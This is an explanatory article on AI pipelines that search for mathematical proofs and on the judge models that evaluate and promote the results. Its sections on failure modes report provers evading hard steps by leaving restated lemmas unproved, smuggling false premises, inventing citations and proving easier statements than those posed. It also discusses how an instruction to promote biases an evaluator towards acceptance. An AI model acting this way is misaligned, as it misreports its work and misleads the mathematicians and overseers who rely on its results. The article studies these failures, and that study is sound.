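# Automated loops that search for mathematical proofs and promote the results

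## What the loop is and how its parts fit together

An automated proof-and-promotion loop is a pipeline in which one language model (a program that produces text in reply to a prompt) searches for proofs of open mathematical problems, while a second, usually cheaper model evaluates the results and has instructions to promote them. Nobody has published a system that matches the whole description, but most of the parts exist, and several people and companies combined some of them in 2026. For now, evidence about the loop has to come from systems that contain parts of it.

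The loop has three roles. The *prover* is the model that generates and revises candidate proofs, which are proposed proofs that no one has yet shown to be correct. The *evaluator* judges whether a candidate is correct or worth keeping. The *promoter* presents a result so that people notice and value it. In this design, the same model is both the evaluator and the promoter.

### Problems, proofs and Lean

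An open problem is a question precise enough to be settled by a proof or disproof, but for which nobody knows of either. Much of the AI work draws on questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in papers and letters until his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website, which listed 565 solved and 652 open problems when Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* appeared. "Open" on such a list means only that no one has yet pointed out a solution. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof of problem 333, presenting it as the first of its kind. Within hours, another user noticed that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper.

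Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, in ordinary mathematical prose that omits steps a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition that goes back to David Hilbert, in which a formal proof is a sequence of formal statements $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ where every $A_i$ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, $A_j$ and $A_j \Rightarrow A_i$. The last statement is the theorem. For example, if $P$ and $P \Rightarrow Q$ are axioms, then the sequence $P$, $P \Rightarrow Q$, $Q$ is a proof of $Q$. A computer can check a formal proof because checking only requires comparing each statement with the axioms and the statements before it.

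Lean is the most widely used language and checker for formal proofs in this field. Its kernel, a small core program, verifies the proofs. The maintainers of Tau Ceti, a Lean library whose code AI systems write and review, describe the rest as support for the kernel: the language and its tactics automate parts of a proof, and libraries such as Mathlib supply known mathematics to build on. The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but it doesn't check whether that statement matches the original question. A mismatch is called a *misformalization*.

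By late 2026 language models were finding important true results. In May an unreleased model from the AI company OpenAI refuted a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in the plane. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, and credited the find to Claude Fable 5, a model from Alpöge's employer, Anthropic. OpenAI followed in October with manuscripts on 372 open problems, 42% of which came with a complete Lean proof, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The news page AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that by early December Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, and posted the proof in Lean, where checking it took under 48 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes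 are announced and failures are not". To measure how often attempts succeed, they gave five AI models the same 68 Erdős problems, all still open in August 2026, with $300 to spend on each. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, resolved 3% of them in Lean and the other four resolved none. Newer models have come out since, but most of a loop's attempts on hard problems will probably still fail.

### The loop in seven steps

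```
Given: a list of open problems, a budget per problem,
       and a record of how people responded to earlier results

1. CHOOSE     problem         <- pick(list, record); notes <- empty
2. GENERATE   candidate       <- Prover(problem, notes)
3. EVALUATE   verdict, reasons <- Evaluator(problem, candidate)
4. DECIDE     if verdict is "pass":   go to 5
              if budget remains:      add reasons to notes; go to 2
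              otherwise:              discard candidate; go to 1
5. ANNOUNCE   announcement    <- Promoter(problem, candidate, verdict)
6. PUBLISH    post(candidate, announcement)
7. FEED BACK  add responses to record; go to 1
```

The problem-choosing step takes the list and the record as input and produces one exact question. A model can make this choice too. Dan Abramov, a programmer and self-described "math noob", asked Claude which problem about surreal numbers (John Conway's number system, which includes infinite quantities) it would most like to work on. Claude picked a conjecture about factorization, arguing that it was the last of Conway's own conjectures about these numbers still open and that Conway's book would turn fifty in 2026. Abramov (2026) writes in *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* that the anniversary settled the choice, and Abramov still doesn't know whether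 the conjecture was really the last one open. So some promotion can enter at the first step, before there is any proof. A month later Abramov had a Lean proof that passed an outside registry's mechanical checks, but mathematicians had not independently verified it.

The prover then receives the problem and any notes from earlier failures, and returns a candidate. The evaluator receives the problem and the candidate, and returns a verdict with reasons. Liam Price, who works with Barreto, ran this part of the loop by hand. According to Quanta Magazine, he would ask a chatbot for a solution, paste it into a fresh instance for checking, and repeat until something looked workable.

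Commercial tools now automate the same cycle. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a user can type a goal, and after each turn of work a small, fast model classifies the goal as "not yet met", "met" or "impossible". If the goal is not yet met, the working model continues, using the small model's stated reason as guidance. According to Anthropic's documentation, the cost of the small model is typically negligible compared with that of the main one. The small model reads only the conversation and does not run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose a condition that the working model's own output can demonstrate, such as a passing test. A Lean proof can meet such a condition because the checker's result can appear in the conversation. For an informal proof, the small model must follow the mathematics itself, and every later step depends on how well it does so.

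A candidate that fails can be sent back for another attempt until the budget runs out. Scientific American reports that companies and academics already use additional models to check a first model's work, return feedback and push it to try harder. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends the company's equivalent feature to people who would otherwise type "Keep going" after every turn. Candidates that still fail when the budget runs out usually go unreported, so Tao's denominator, the total number of attempts, is lost. Left to Solve, a website where people point their own AI agents at open problems, is an exception because it keeps a public "graveyard" of attempts handed back, with the reasons.

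The promoter takes each candidate that passes, along with its verdict, and produces an announcement such as a post, summary, picture or paper. This step adds no evidence that the proof is right, but it can preserve or lose the existing evidence. On ProofAtlas, where agents turn successful proof attempts into papers and infographics, each result carries a label such as "Lean formalization checked · acceptance review open". The caption of one infographic about the Collatz problem says that the full conjecture remains open. Leaving out the label and caption would make the announcement more exciting without changing the mathematics.

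Publication makes the candidate and its announcement a public claim, but it doesn't make them accepted mathematics. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) insist on the difference between posting a result and submitting it to the community that vets and digests results. They argue that people come to believe a theorem after they have read, criticized and absorbed it, and that the attention this takes is scarce. Their paper is a polemic against OpenAI's October release, which they call industrial pollution, but one can accept the distinction without going that far. The loop can post a result by itself, but other people have to agree to vet it.

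Their responses then go into the record. Some will be corrections and objections, and others will be shares, comments and points. Left to Solve, for example, has a leaderboard, a share button and the headline "Make history", although its agents had solved no open problem when the site's counter showed 368 Lean proofs, mostly of known results. The designer has to decide which responses count. Counting corrections would steer the next choice towards problems where earlier proofs held up, while counting attention would steer it towards famous problems, whether or not earlier proofs had held up.

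### Judging a proof and advocating it

"Evaluator" can mean a judge, who looks for the step in a proof that fails, or an advocate, who explains why the result is good and why a reader should care. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, uses models for many jobs, including attempting proofs. When an argument looks promising, Idrissi uses two or three other models as judges, asking them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically as well. Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that the models' agreement settles nothing, but their objections save time.

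In practice the two jobs easily become mixed. For its entry to First Proof, a challenge built on research-level problems, OpenAI set up an exchange between its prover and ChatGPT for "verification, formatting, and style". Improving style is far from promoting a result, but ChatGPT was helping both to check the arguments and to make them presentable. For some problems, people then picked the best of a few attempts.

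Giving one model both jobs creates a conflict of interest. The model needn't have interests in the human sense for this to be a problem; it is enough that its two instructions pull in different directions. Suppose the evaluator puts the probability that a candidate is correct at $p$. Passing a correct proof is worth $g$, and passing a wrong one costs $c$. A pure judge should pass the candidate when $pg > (1-p)c$, that is, when

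$$p > \frac{c}{g+c}.$$

Now add the instruction to promote, and let every published result earn a bonus $b$, right or wrong, because each one is something to announce. The condition becomes

$$p > \frac{c-b}{g+c}.$$

With $g = 1$ and $c = 9$, the judge needs 90% confidence to accept a proof. A bonus of 4 lowers that threshold to 50%. These numbers are only illustrative, and a language model does not literally compute such a sum, so experiments would have to measure how far an instruction to promote shifts a real model's verdicts. It is clear enough, however, that the instruction favors acceptance, because a promoter that finds a fatal error has nothing to promote.

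Combining the two roles causes a second problem, even if the verdicts stay honest. Readers of the announcement would most like to know the evaluator's doubts, but they learn of them only through a writer instructed to make the result attractive. The remedy is to separate judging from promoting, which would take one more call to a cheap model. Claude Code's designers already apply the same separation to the prover, by having a fresh model decide whether its work is finished.

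In Anthropic's work on the Riemann zeta function in August 2026, which preceded the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, different copies of Claude did different jobs. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) lists about 60 copies: two that developed the key ideas, 13 that contributed to them, 30 that tried for new ideas and failed, 13 that checked the arguments and two that helped to write the first paper. That paper (Claude, 2026) names Claude as its author and attributes the argument and its verification to Claude, while two of Anthropic's mathematicians "take responsibility for its communication".

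The same project involved plenty of encouragement, which is easy to confuse with promotion. Jarred Sumner, the staff member who set the task, mostly sent Claude messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". After 650 ideas that led nowhere, a second attempt raised the proven share of the function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), saw in this work a capacity for interesting research beyond solving set problems. Goedecke (2026) argues in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* that encouragement seems to help because models underrate themselves and give up early. Hype directed at the prover is fairly harmless because it uses computing time but an evaluator still checks the result before it reaches the public, whereas a promoter's hype comes after the last check.

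### Star Fleet Math, a nearby example

Of the systems that have been built and publicly described, Colin Snyder's Star Fleet Math may come closest to the full loop. A desktop app controls up to 20 "starships", each running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on its own server and working on a separate problem in Lean. They can search a large collection of Lean theorems and an index of research papers, use extra processors for big computations, and reuse what earlier runs proved, because every verified theorem goes into a shared memory. Claude Fable reviews the answers they submit. When Fable approves one, the system texts Snyder to ask for a further review. The website then presents each "proposed solution" with the question, the result and its Lean statement, and a longer report. It lists 27, all for Erdős problems.

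In Snyder's project, GPT-5.6 is the prover and Fable the evaluator, with Lean and a person as additional checks. The design calls for a cheap evaluator, but Fable is one of Anthropic's strongest models. The promoter's role is less clear, because Snyder does not say on the website who or what writes the reports. Fable probably does, since a reader who commented on the project attributed the reports to Fable and complained that they were hard to follow, and Snyder thanked the reader and promised more readable ones without disputing the attribution. There is no evidence that Snyder instructs any model to promote the results. However, the report on problem 123 presents its central step under the heading "The key breakthrough", so a report can use promotional language without any known instruction to do so.

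The answer to Problem 123 also depends on how the problem is worded. As posted, it asks whether, for any three whole numbers $a, b, c \geq 1$ of which no two share a factor greater than 1, every large integer is a sum of distinct products of their powers, none of which divides another. Taken literally, the answer is no, because if all three numbers are 1, the only available product is 1. The Lean theorem requires all three to be greater than 1 and labels this the "intended" statement. Erdős surely meant this version, but Lean cannot determine which version he meant.

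Snyder has since withdrawn two other proposed solutions, to problems 129 and 130. Readers had found the report on 129 very confusing and had pointed out that the result for 130 solved only part of the problem. Snyder says that the Lean proofs behind both were sound and have not changed, and that the fault was in how the results were framed.

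## How a language model searches for proofs

The simplest way to search for a proof is to ask a model for one many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and costs $c$, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-s)^k,$$

and each success costs $c/s$ on average. An attempt that costs 12 dollars and succeeds 2% of the time would give a 64% chance of a proof within 50 attempts, at an average of 600 dollars per success.

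On most open problems, though, $s$ is probably so close to zero that repeated attempts alone won't produce a proof. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave two research problems in probability to GPT-5.5 Pro five times each, and all ten proofs left out essential steps. Their system, also called QED, solved both problems using models of the same generation.

Letting a model think for longer also has limits. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave more and more computing power to Gemini Deep Think, a Google model that explores several ideas at once. Its scores on olympiad problems rose substantially and then leveled off. It was much less accurate on PhD-level exercises, and the team concluded that more computation would not be enough for research.

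Using a variety of language models can help a search. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs that look for mathematical objects, and ordinary code scores what the programs find. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about a thirtieth as much per word of output. On an easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Yet runs that mixed in some cheap models sometimes beat runs that used only expensive ones, perhaps because the cheap models added variety to the suggestions.

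### Criticism and revision

A search improves on plain repetition when each attempt builds on the last. Feng and colleagues used this idea to build Aletheia, an agent on top of Deep Think that writes informal proofs. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for faults and a reviser repairs them. The cycle continues until the verifier approves the solution or the agent reaches a preset limit on attempts, so Aletheia can report failure.

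Feng and colleagues noticed that a model often finds faults in a proof it has just written if it sees the finished solution without the reasoning that led there. They offer two guesses as to why. Training may reward a model for bluffing when it doesn't know the answer, or a long train of thought may make a wrong conclusion look likely. Whatever the cause, Aletheia scored 95.1% on 30 olympiad-style proof problems and beat Deep Think at every level of computation tested. On the PhD-level exercises it answered fewer than 60%, but more than 82% of those answers were correct.

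The team also gave Deep Think 13 Erdős problems for which Aletheia had found correct answers, some of them already in the literature. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice the computation. Unlike the olympiad comparison, this one is biased in Aletheia's favor because it includes only problems Aletheia had answered correctly.

ProofCouncil has a similar cycle, with an author and a critic that both run on GPT-5.5 Pro. Liam Price, who had earlier run the loop by hand, helped build it. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes an author that maintains three files: the proof, a bibliography, and notes on ideas and failed attempts. The author can ask a "council" of three models, which answer without seeing each other's replies, or have another agent run algebra software.

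The critic's memory of earlier rounds lets it follow the author's progress but may also accustom it to a bad argument. ProofCouncil therefore resets the critic every three rounds, and it returns a proof only if a critic with no memory of the project also accepts it. On one problem in the second round of First Proof, the critic with a memory accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof, and the fresh critics rejected them all.

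ProofCouncil submitted answers to nine of the ten First Proof problems and failed to answer the tenth because of repeated timeouts. Referees judged six of the answers correct up to minor revisions. ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 and solved four of the same nine problems. The $350 would have paid for about 29 such queries per problem. The comparison doesn't show whether those queries would have solved as many problems, and someone would have had to pick out the correct proof from among the answers.

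According to GPT-5.5 Pro's reading of the logs, when ProofCouncil failed, the author had typically patched the same gap again and again without getting closer to a proof.

### Splitting a problem into lemmas

An and colleagues saw the opposite behavior in the models they tried. At the first hard step, a model would drop its plan and start another, so it never pursued one idea long enough to make it work. To address this, QED separates planning from proving. In its "decomposition mode", one agent writes a plan made up of lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove the main one. Each lemma must be an exact statement, and the plan records which lemmas depend on which and where the main difficulty lies. A prover then writes a complete proof that follows the plan, and verifiers check it.

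When the proof fails, another agent diagnoses the failure and chooses among three responses:

- if the plan is sound, the prover revises the proof;
- if the plan has gaps, the planner repairs it;
- if the whole approach looks wrong, the planner starts again.

Each response has a limit, such as three proofs for each version of a plan. The search can therefore retry a good plan after a mistake in the written proof, but it can't use up the whole budget on a hopeless one.

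QED also has a simpler mode without a plan, in which up to three models write proofs in parallel, up to three verifiers check each proof, and a selector picks the best. The idea behind using several models is that each has its own blind spots. That may be true, but QED's successes are not evidence for it, because An and colleagues list a single model in all the main roles for every problem QED solved.

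The evidence for planning is a little better. Experts contributed 18 research projects with no known solution, and QED solved five, at costs between $50 and $1,000. Two of the five were the probability problems that repeated queries had failed to solve. Without a plan, QED kept changing strategy on both and never wrote more than 10 pages, but with one it produced proofs of 20 and 15 pages, which the expert accepted. Two problems are too few to estimate how much planning helps. Even with all this structure, a GPT-5.5 verifier passed only 17 of the 214 candidates it checked.

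### Searching in Lean

A search in Lean gets exact error messages after every edit, whereas an informal search depends on the quality of its critic. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents built at Google DeepMind on a common framework, AlphaProof Nexus. Each agent starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has the word `sorry` where the proof should be. Lean accepts `sorry` as a placeholder, so an agent can write a partial proof, called a "sketch", and fill the gaps later. The search succeeds when no gaps remain and a separate check confirms that the agent has not tampered with the theorem.

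The basic agent runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that share nothing. Each copy edits its file, reads Lean's error messages and edits again. If the proof still has gaps at the end of a session, the copy adds a comment on what it has learned and starts a new session from the same file. When one copy finishes a proof, the others stop.

The strongest agent adds AlphaProof, an older system for olympiad-level proofs in Lean, and a shared pool of sketches. The prover can send AlphaProof a gap, and AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. Each new session starts from one sketch in the pool and includes two more for inspiration, so that a good idea can spread from one copy to the others.

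To decide which sketches to develop, the agent needs some measure of how promising an unfinished proof is. Lean can't provide one, because it only reports whether a file compiles and whether gaps remain. So a cheap model did rank partial proofs. Gemini 3.0 Flash, which costs less than the prover's model, compared seven sketches at a time and ordered them by the clarity of the strategy, the plausibility of the remaining gaps and the novelty of the approach. The system turned these rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. From the 64 top-rated sketches it then chose the one with the highest value of

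$$r + 0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{v+1},$$

where $r$ is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, $v$ is the number of times the search has already used it, and $N$ is the total number of uses across all 64. Suppose $N = 100$. The top-rated sketch, if already used nine times, gets $1 + 0.2 = 1.2$, while an unused sketch with a rating of 0.3 gets $0.3 + 2 = 2.3$ and goes first. The formula favors high ratings but makes sure that neglected sketches get a turn.

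Flash had much less power here than the evaluator in a proof-and-promotion loop. Its rankings determined where effort went, but Lean checked the proofs, so a bad ranking could waste money but could not get a false proof accepted. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried Flash as the prover on nine Erdős problems that the strongest agent had solved, and it solved none.

Those nine came from a run on 353 Erdős problems that people had already stated in Lean. The agent stopped working on a problem after 3,000 sessions without a proof, and the model cost a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on number patterns. The success rate was higher, 9% against 2.5%, but the conjectures had been filtered. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a later benchmark that uses the same set, Gemini had picked 500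 from a list of 2,649, with instructions to avoid famous problems and look for good candidates for automated proof.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the simpler agents on the nine solved Erdős problems. To their surprise, the basic agent solved all nine, given 100 attempts at each. On two hard problems, numbers 125 and 138, the strongest agent was two to five times cheaper. On the others in the main comparison, the strongest agent cost about twice as much as the basic one. The test included only problems the strongest agent had already solved, so it doesn't show whether the basic agent would have solved any of the other 344. It also doesn't separate the value of Flash's rankings from that of the shared pool.

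Later work strengthens the case for simple loops. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave one model a Lean file and search tools. If a proof was rejected, the model started another round with a summary of progress so far. They compared h1 with the DeepMind agents on five of the same Erdős problems, using the same Gemini model. Single long h1 attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the strongest DeepMind agent. However, all 16 of h1's attempts at problem 125 failed. With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 settled eight of 236 statements listed as open.

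Some informal searches have also succeeded with simple setups. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and coding agents working in a folder of files to prove five new results in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, and checked and edited the proofs themselves. Elaborate designs may still help on the hardest problems, but a new one should have to outperform a simple loop with the same model and budget.

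### When to stop, and what a proof costs

A search can stop when it finds an acceptable proof or runs out of rounds, money or time, and ProofCouncil uses all four conditions. The model's own readiness to stop is a poor guide to when the search should end. Moalla and colleagues tested Claude Code and h1 with the same model on 100 advanced algebra problems. Claude Code solved 63 with its usual tools and 73 with h1's instructions and Lean tools, while h1 solved 83, partly because its loop doesn't let the model quit after a rejection. Successful attempts by h1 took up to 95 hours.

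| Design | What checks the proof | What ends a search | Solved | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | A verifier reading prose | Approval, or a limit on attempts | Scored 95.1% on 30 olympiad-style problems | — |
| QED | Separate verifiers for structure and detail | Acceptance, or limits on proofs and plans | 5 of 18 research projects | $50 to $1,000 per solved project |
| ProofCouncil | A critic, then a fresh critic | Acceptance, or a limit on rounds, money or time | 6 of 10 First Proof problems | About $350 per problem |
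| AlphaProof Nexus, strongest agent | Lean | A complete Lean proof, or 3,000 sessions | 9 of 353 Erdős problems, 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures | A few hundred dollars per Erdős problem |

The costs in the table are not directly comparable, because QED's figures cover only the projects it solved, while ProofCouncil's is an average that includes failures. When a loop runs over a long list of open problems, failures make up most of the cost. If each of the 353 Erdős searches had cost $300, the total would have come to almost $12,000 for each of the nine successes. The true figure may be higher, since failed searches ran the longest. In the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra cost up to about $10,000 for each of its two successes, counting the failures.

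Announcements rarely include enough information for this calculation. In mid-2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results and said each had cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

### What prompts do

The prompt defines what counts as a solution and can also organize the search. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks of points and edges. The conjecture is that any network without a "bridge" (an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the network) has a collection of loops such that every edge lies on exactly two of them.

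The company published the full text of its instructions as OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. The prompt first defines every term and lists results that would not count, such as a proof for special kinds of network. It then gives the model up to 64 agents to run at once, and explains how to manage them:

- Start with very different approaches, and don't tell most agents which one currently looks best.
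- Keep a register of approaches, and move agents away from crowded ones.
- Mark a route as blocked if it depends on a missing lemma as hard as the conjecture itself, and reopen it only for a new idea.
- Have adversarial agents check every candidate for particular mistakes, such as a loop that uses the same edge twice.

QED and ProofCouncil do much of this in code, whereas here the model gets a page or two of English instructions to do it itself.

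The rest of the prompt is about effort. It tells the model to assume that a proof exists, not to search the web for whether the problem is open, and to spend "at least 8 hours" before considering giving up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the run took just under an hour, so the model did not follow the eight-hour instruction literally, although 64 agents can do a lot of work in an hour. Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, thinks most of the prompt is there to make the model put in the necessary effort.

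OpenAI published one prompt that worked but no results for other versions, so outsiders can't tell which instructions mattered. Telling a model to assume that a proof exists may keep it from giving up on a true conjecture just because people have failed to prove it. But if the conjecture is false, the instruction would push the model towards a bogus proof and away from a counterexample.

Some users go further and encourage the prover itself. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, used AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he recalls that the system worked better with positive reinforcement such as "You can do this", and adds, "We don't know why."

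The evidence that encouragement helps is weak. Gómez-Serrano gave an impression from months of use, without figures. AlphaEvolve mostly searches for high-scoring objects, which is a different task from writing a proof. In their controlled comparisons, Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of parallel processes and the choice of model, but not the encouragement. Jarred Sumner's "believe in yourself" messages to Claude are also anecdotal evidence.

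*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) offers more systematic evidence, but not about proofs. In its experiments, motivating prompts raised the models' own ratings of their motivation, and higher ratings correlated with better performance. That correlation might only mean that models give higher ratings to tasks they are good at.

Moalla and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test on open problems. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. The detailed prompts told the prover not to give up just because a problem was open. But they also described the tools and set rules for disproofs and for keeping the statement intact, and any of these could explain the gain.

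Telling a model "don't stop" might help because a model that keeps working gets more chances to find a proof. It is less obvious how praise would help. A fair test would run the same problems on the same budget, with and without the encouraging sentence.

### How the proofs fail

In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) sort failed proofs into four types. They worked from reports by the mathematicians who had set the first ten First Proof questions, then examined eight new proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of those questions. Eight proofs by a fairly weak model can't show how common each type is among the best systems, but the builders of the larger systems describe much the same problems.

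"Premise smuggling" means presenting a false or unjustified claim in the middle of a proof as common knowledge. One First Proof question was whether two probability measures from quantum field theory assign probability zero to the same events, and they don't. The model wrote that one of them was equivalent to a simpler measure and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". Its reasoning from there was correct, but the false claim led to the wrong answer. All eight Flash proofs depended on an unsupported claim.

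An and colleagues noticed that such claims tend to appear at the hard step of a proof, where models wrote "clearly" after writing out the easy steps at length. QED therefore makes the prover label its hardest original steps and give every detail there. When they removed this rule, the prover worked out the easier half of a result and only sketched the harder half. The same evasion is visible in Lean, where the agents built by Tsoukalas and colleagues often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left that lemma as a `sorry`. Instructing the agents not to do this had no effect.

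Invented references are another type of error. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee confirmed none in the Flash proofs, but stronger models had produced them in First Proof, and An and colleagues found errors in a high percentage of citations when nothing checked them. Without internet access, the model used by Feng and colleagues cited a paper on knots that does not exist. After training in web search, it was more likely to cite a real paper for a theorem that the paper does not contain. Checking only that a reference exists will miss this error, so QED's verifier has to find the exact statement in the source.

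A proof can also fail even when each of its parts is correct. In one First Proof answer, the model showed that a surface with corners could be smoothed near each corner, but it never checked that the separate smoothings fit together where they met. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the question, warned that a gap like this is hard to spot because the proof looks complete.

The remaining type is an answer to an easier question than the one posed. In another First Proof problem, the task was to find a random process that settles into a given distribution, but processes whose rules simply use that distribution were not allowed. The model built one of these disallowed processes. An and colleagues saw models add an assumption or prove a special case and present the result as the full theorem, so QED's first check compares the original problem with the proved statement word by word. Feng and colleagues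 report that when a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer.

Further rounds of criticism may not fix this. Before First Proof, Schmitt and colleagues ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems, mostly from mathematicians at ETH Zurich, and received reviews of 21 results. Reviewers found no false proofs among the outputs that claimed a full solution, but two solved easier problems than the ones submitted. The critic was unlikely to detect the difference because it interpreted the question the same way as the author.

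## How well a cheap model can judge a proof

An evaluator can pass a wrong proof, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. False negatives waste good proofs, usually without anyone noticing. False positives do more harm in a proof-and-promotion loop because the wrong proofs go straight to the promoter. Measurements of how often language models pass wrong answers or proofs range from 2% to more than 60%, depending on the model, its instructions and how plausible the wrong proofs look.

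### Ways to ask for a verdict

The simplest method is to give a model the problem and the proof and ask whether the proof is correct. The results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) tested several prompts on 204 competition proofs that people had already graded, taking the majority verdict from five readings of each proof. With a general prompt, the small open model Qwen3-30B passed almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it passed were correct. A strict prompt, which told the model to pass a proof only if every step was rigorously justified, raised that share to 58%, and the model still passed 87% of the correct proofs. Switching to the larger GPT-OSS-120B with the general prompt raised the share less, to 42%. With the strict prompt,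 the larger model reached 94% but rejected more than half of the correct proofs.

A judge can also score a proof against a marking scheme, for example from 0 to 7 as olympiad graders do. Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for points over a plain yes or no for picking the best of several proofs. A more basic obstacle is that a marking scheme normally comes from a known solution, which an open problem doesn't have.

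A loop can also show the model two proofs and ask which is better. A knockout tournament among $n$ proofs takes $n-1$ comparisons, and comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$. Comparisons always produce a winner, even when every proof is wrong, so a loop can't use them to decide whether to publish. They can help a search decide where to direct its effort, as Gemini Flash's rankings of unfinished Lean proofs did.

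Several readings of the same proof can be combined into a vote. Mahdavi and colleagues found that more readings improved the choice among proofs, but the gains stopped at about 32 readings per proof. They also found that at least one of several readings often catches the mistake in a flawed proof, but a majority vote discards that reading if most of the others miss the mistake. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a "pessimistic" rule, which accepts a proof only if it passes all eight readings. This rule can reject many correct proofs. A correct proof with a 95% chance of passing each reading, independently, has only a 66% chance of passing all eight.

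Finally, a judge can look for the first error and stop there. Kong and colleagues advise against this, because model-written proofs often contain a harmless slip, such as a notation mistake, well before the fatal error. They instead had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones. A more thorough judge splits the proof into steps and checks each one. When Mahdavi and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-120B on 429 competition proofs, the share of passed proofs that were correct rose from 74% to 89%, but the judge passed only 36% of the correct proofs, down from 79%.

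*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a newer step-by-step checker that did better on a small test. It confirmed each suspected flaw before reporting it, caught all 10 invalid research-level proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones. Ordinary judges repeatedly passed some of the invalid proofs, including one from Aletheia. The checker wrongly rejected one of the three other valid proofs because it applied a definition literally. The stated condition allowed zeros on the diagonal of a matrix, which would lead to division by zero later in the proof, but the human expert assumed the diagonal was positive. Ten invalid proofs are too few to establish a low error rate. A checker that missed a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

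The costs differ widely. For 16 candidate proofs, the number of calls to the model would be:

| Method | Calls | Can it reject all 16? |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on each | 16 | Yes |
| One score on each | 16, plus the work of writing a marking scheme | Yes |
| Knockout comparisons | 15 | No |
| Comparison of every pair | 120 | No |
| Eight readings of each | 128 | Yes |
| Thirty-two readings of each | 512 | Yes |
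| Step by step, with 20 steps per proof | 336 | Yes |

Methods can also be combined. Mahdavi and colleagues generated 256 proofs of one hard olympiad problem, cut them to 16 in a knockout tournament, and had a model read each of the remaining proofs 32 times. This takes about 750 model calls, whereas reading all 256 proofs 32 times would take more than 8,000. The procedure selected a correct proof half the time.

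### Cheap judges on research-level proofs

The closest test to the loop's evaluator comes from the Ramanujan Challenge, run by a group at the Technion in Israel in July and August 2026. The organizers posed two open conjectures and eight formulas about constants such as π. They had proved the formulas but not published the proofs. They received 228 submissions, containing 4,802 pages of prose proofs and more than a million lines of code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempt to grade them all.

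The eight formulas had 137 submissions, not counting superseded versions. Human reviewers judged 54 of the prose proofs correct, 30 partial and 53 seriously flawed. Three inexpensive current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, then graded the proofs on the same three-level scale.

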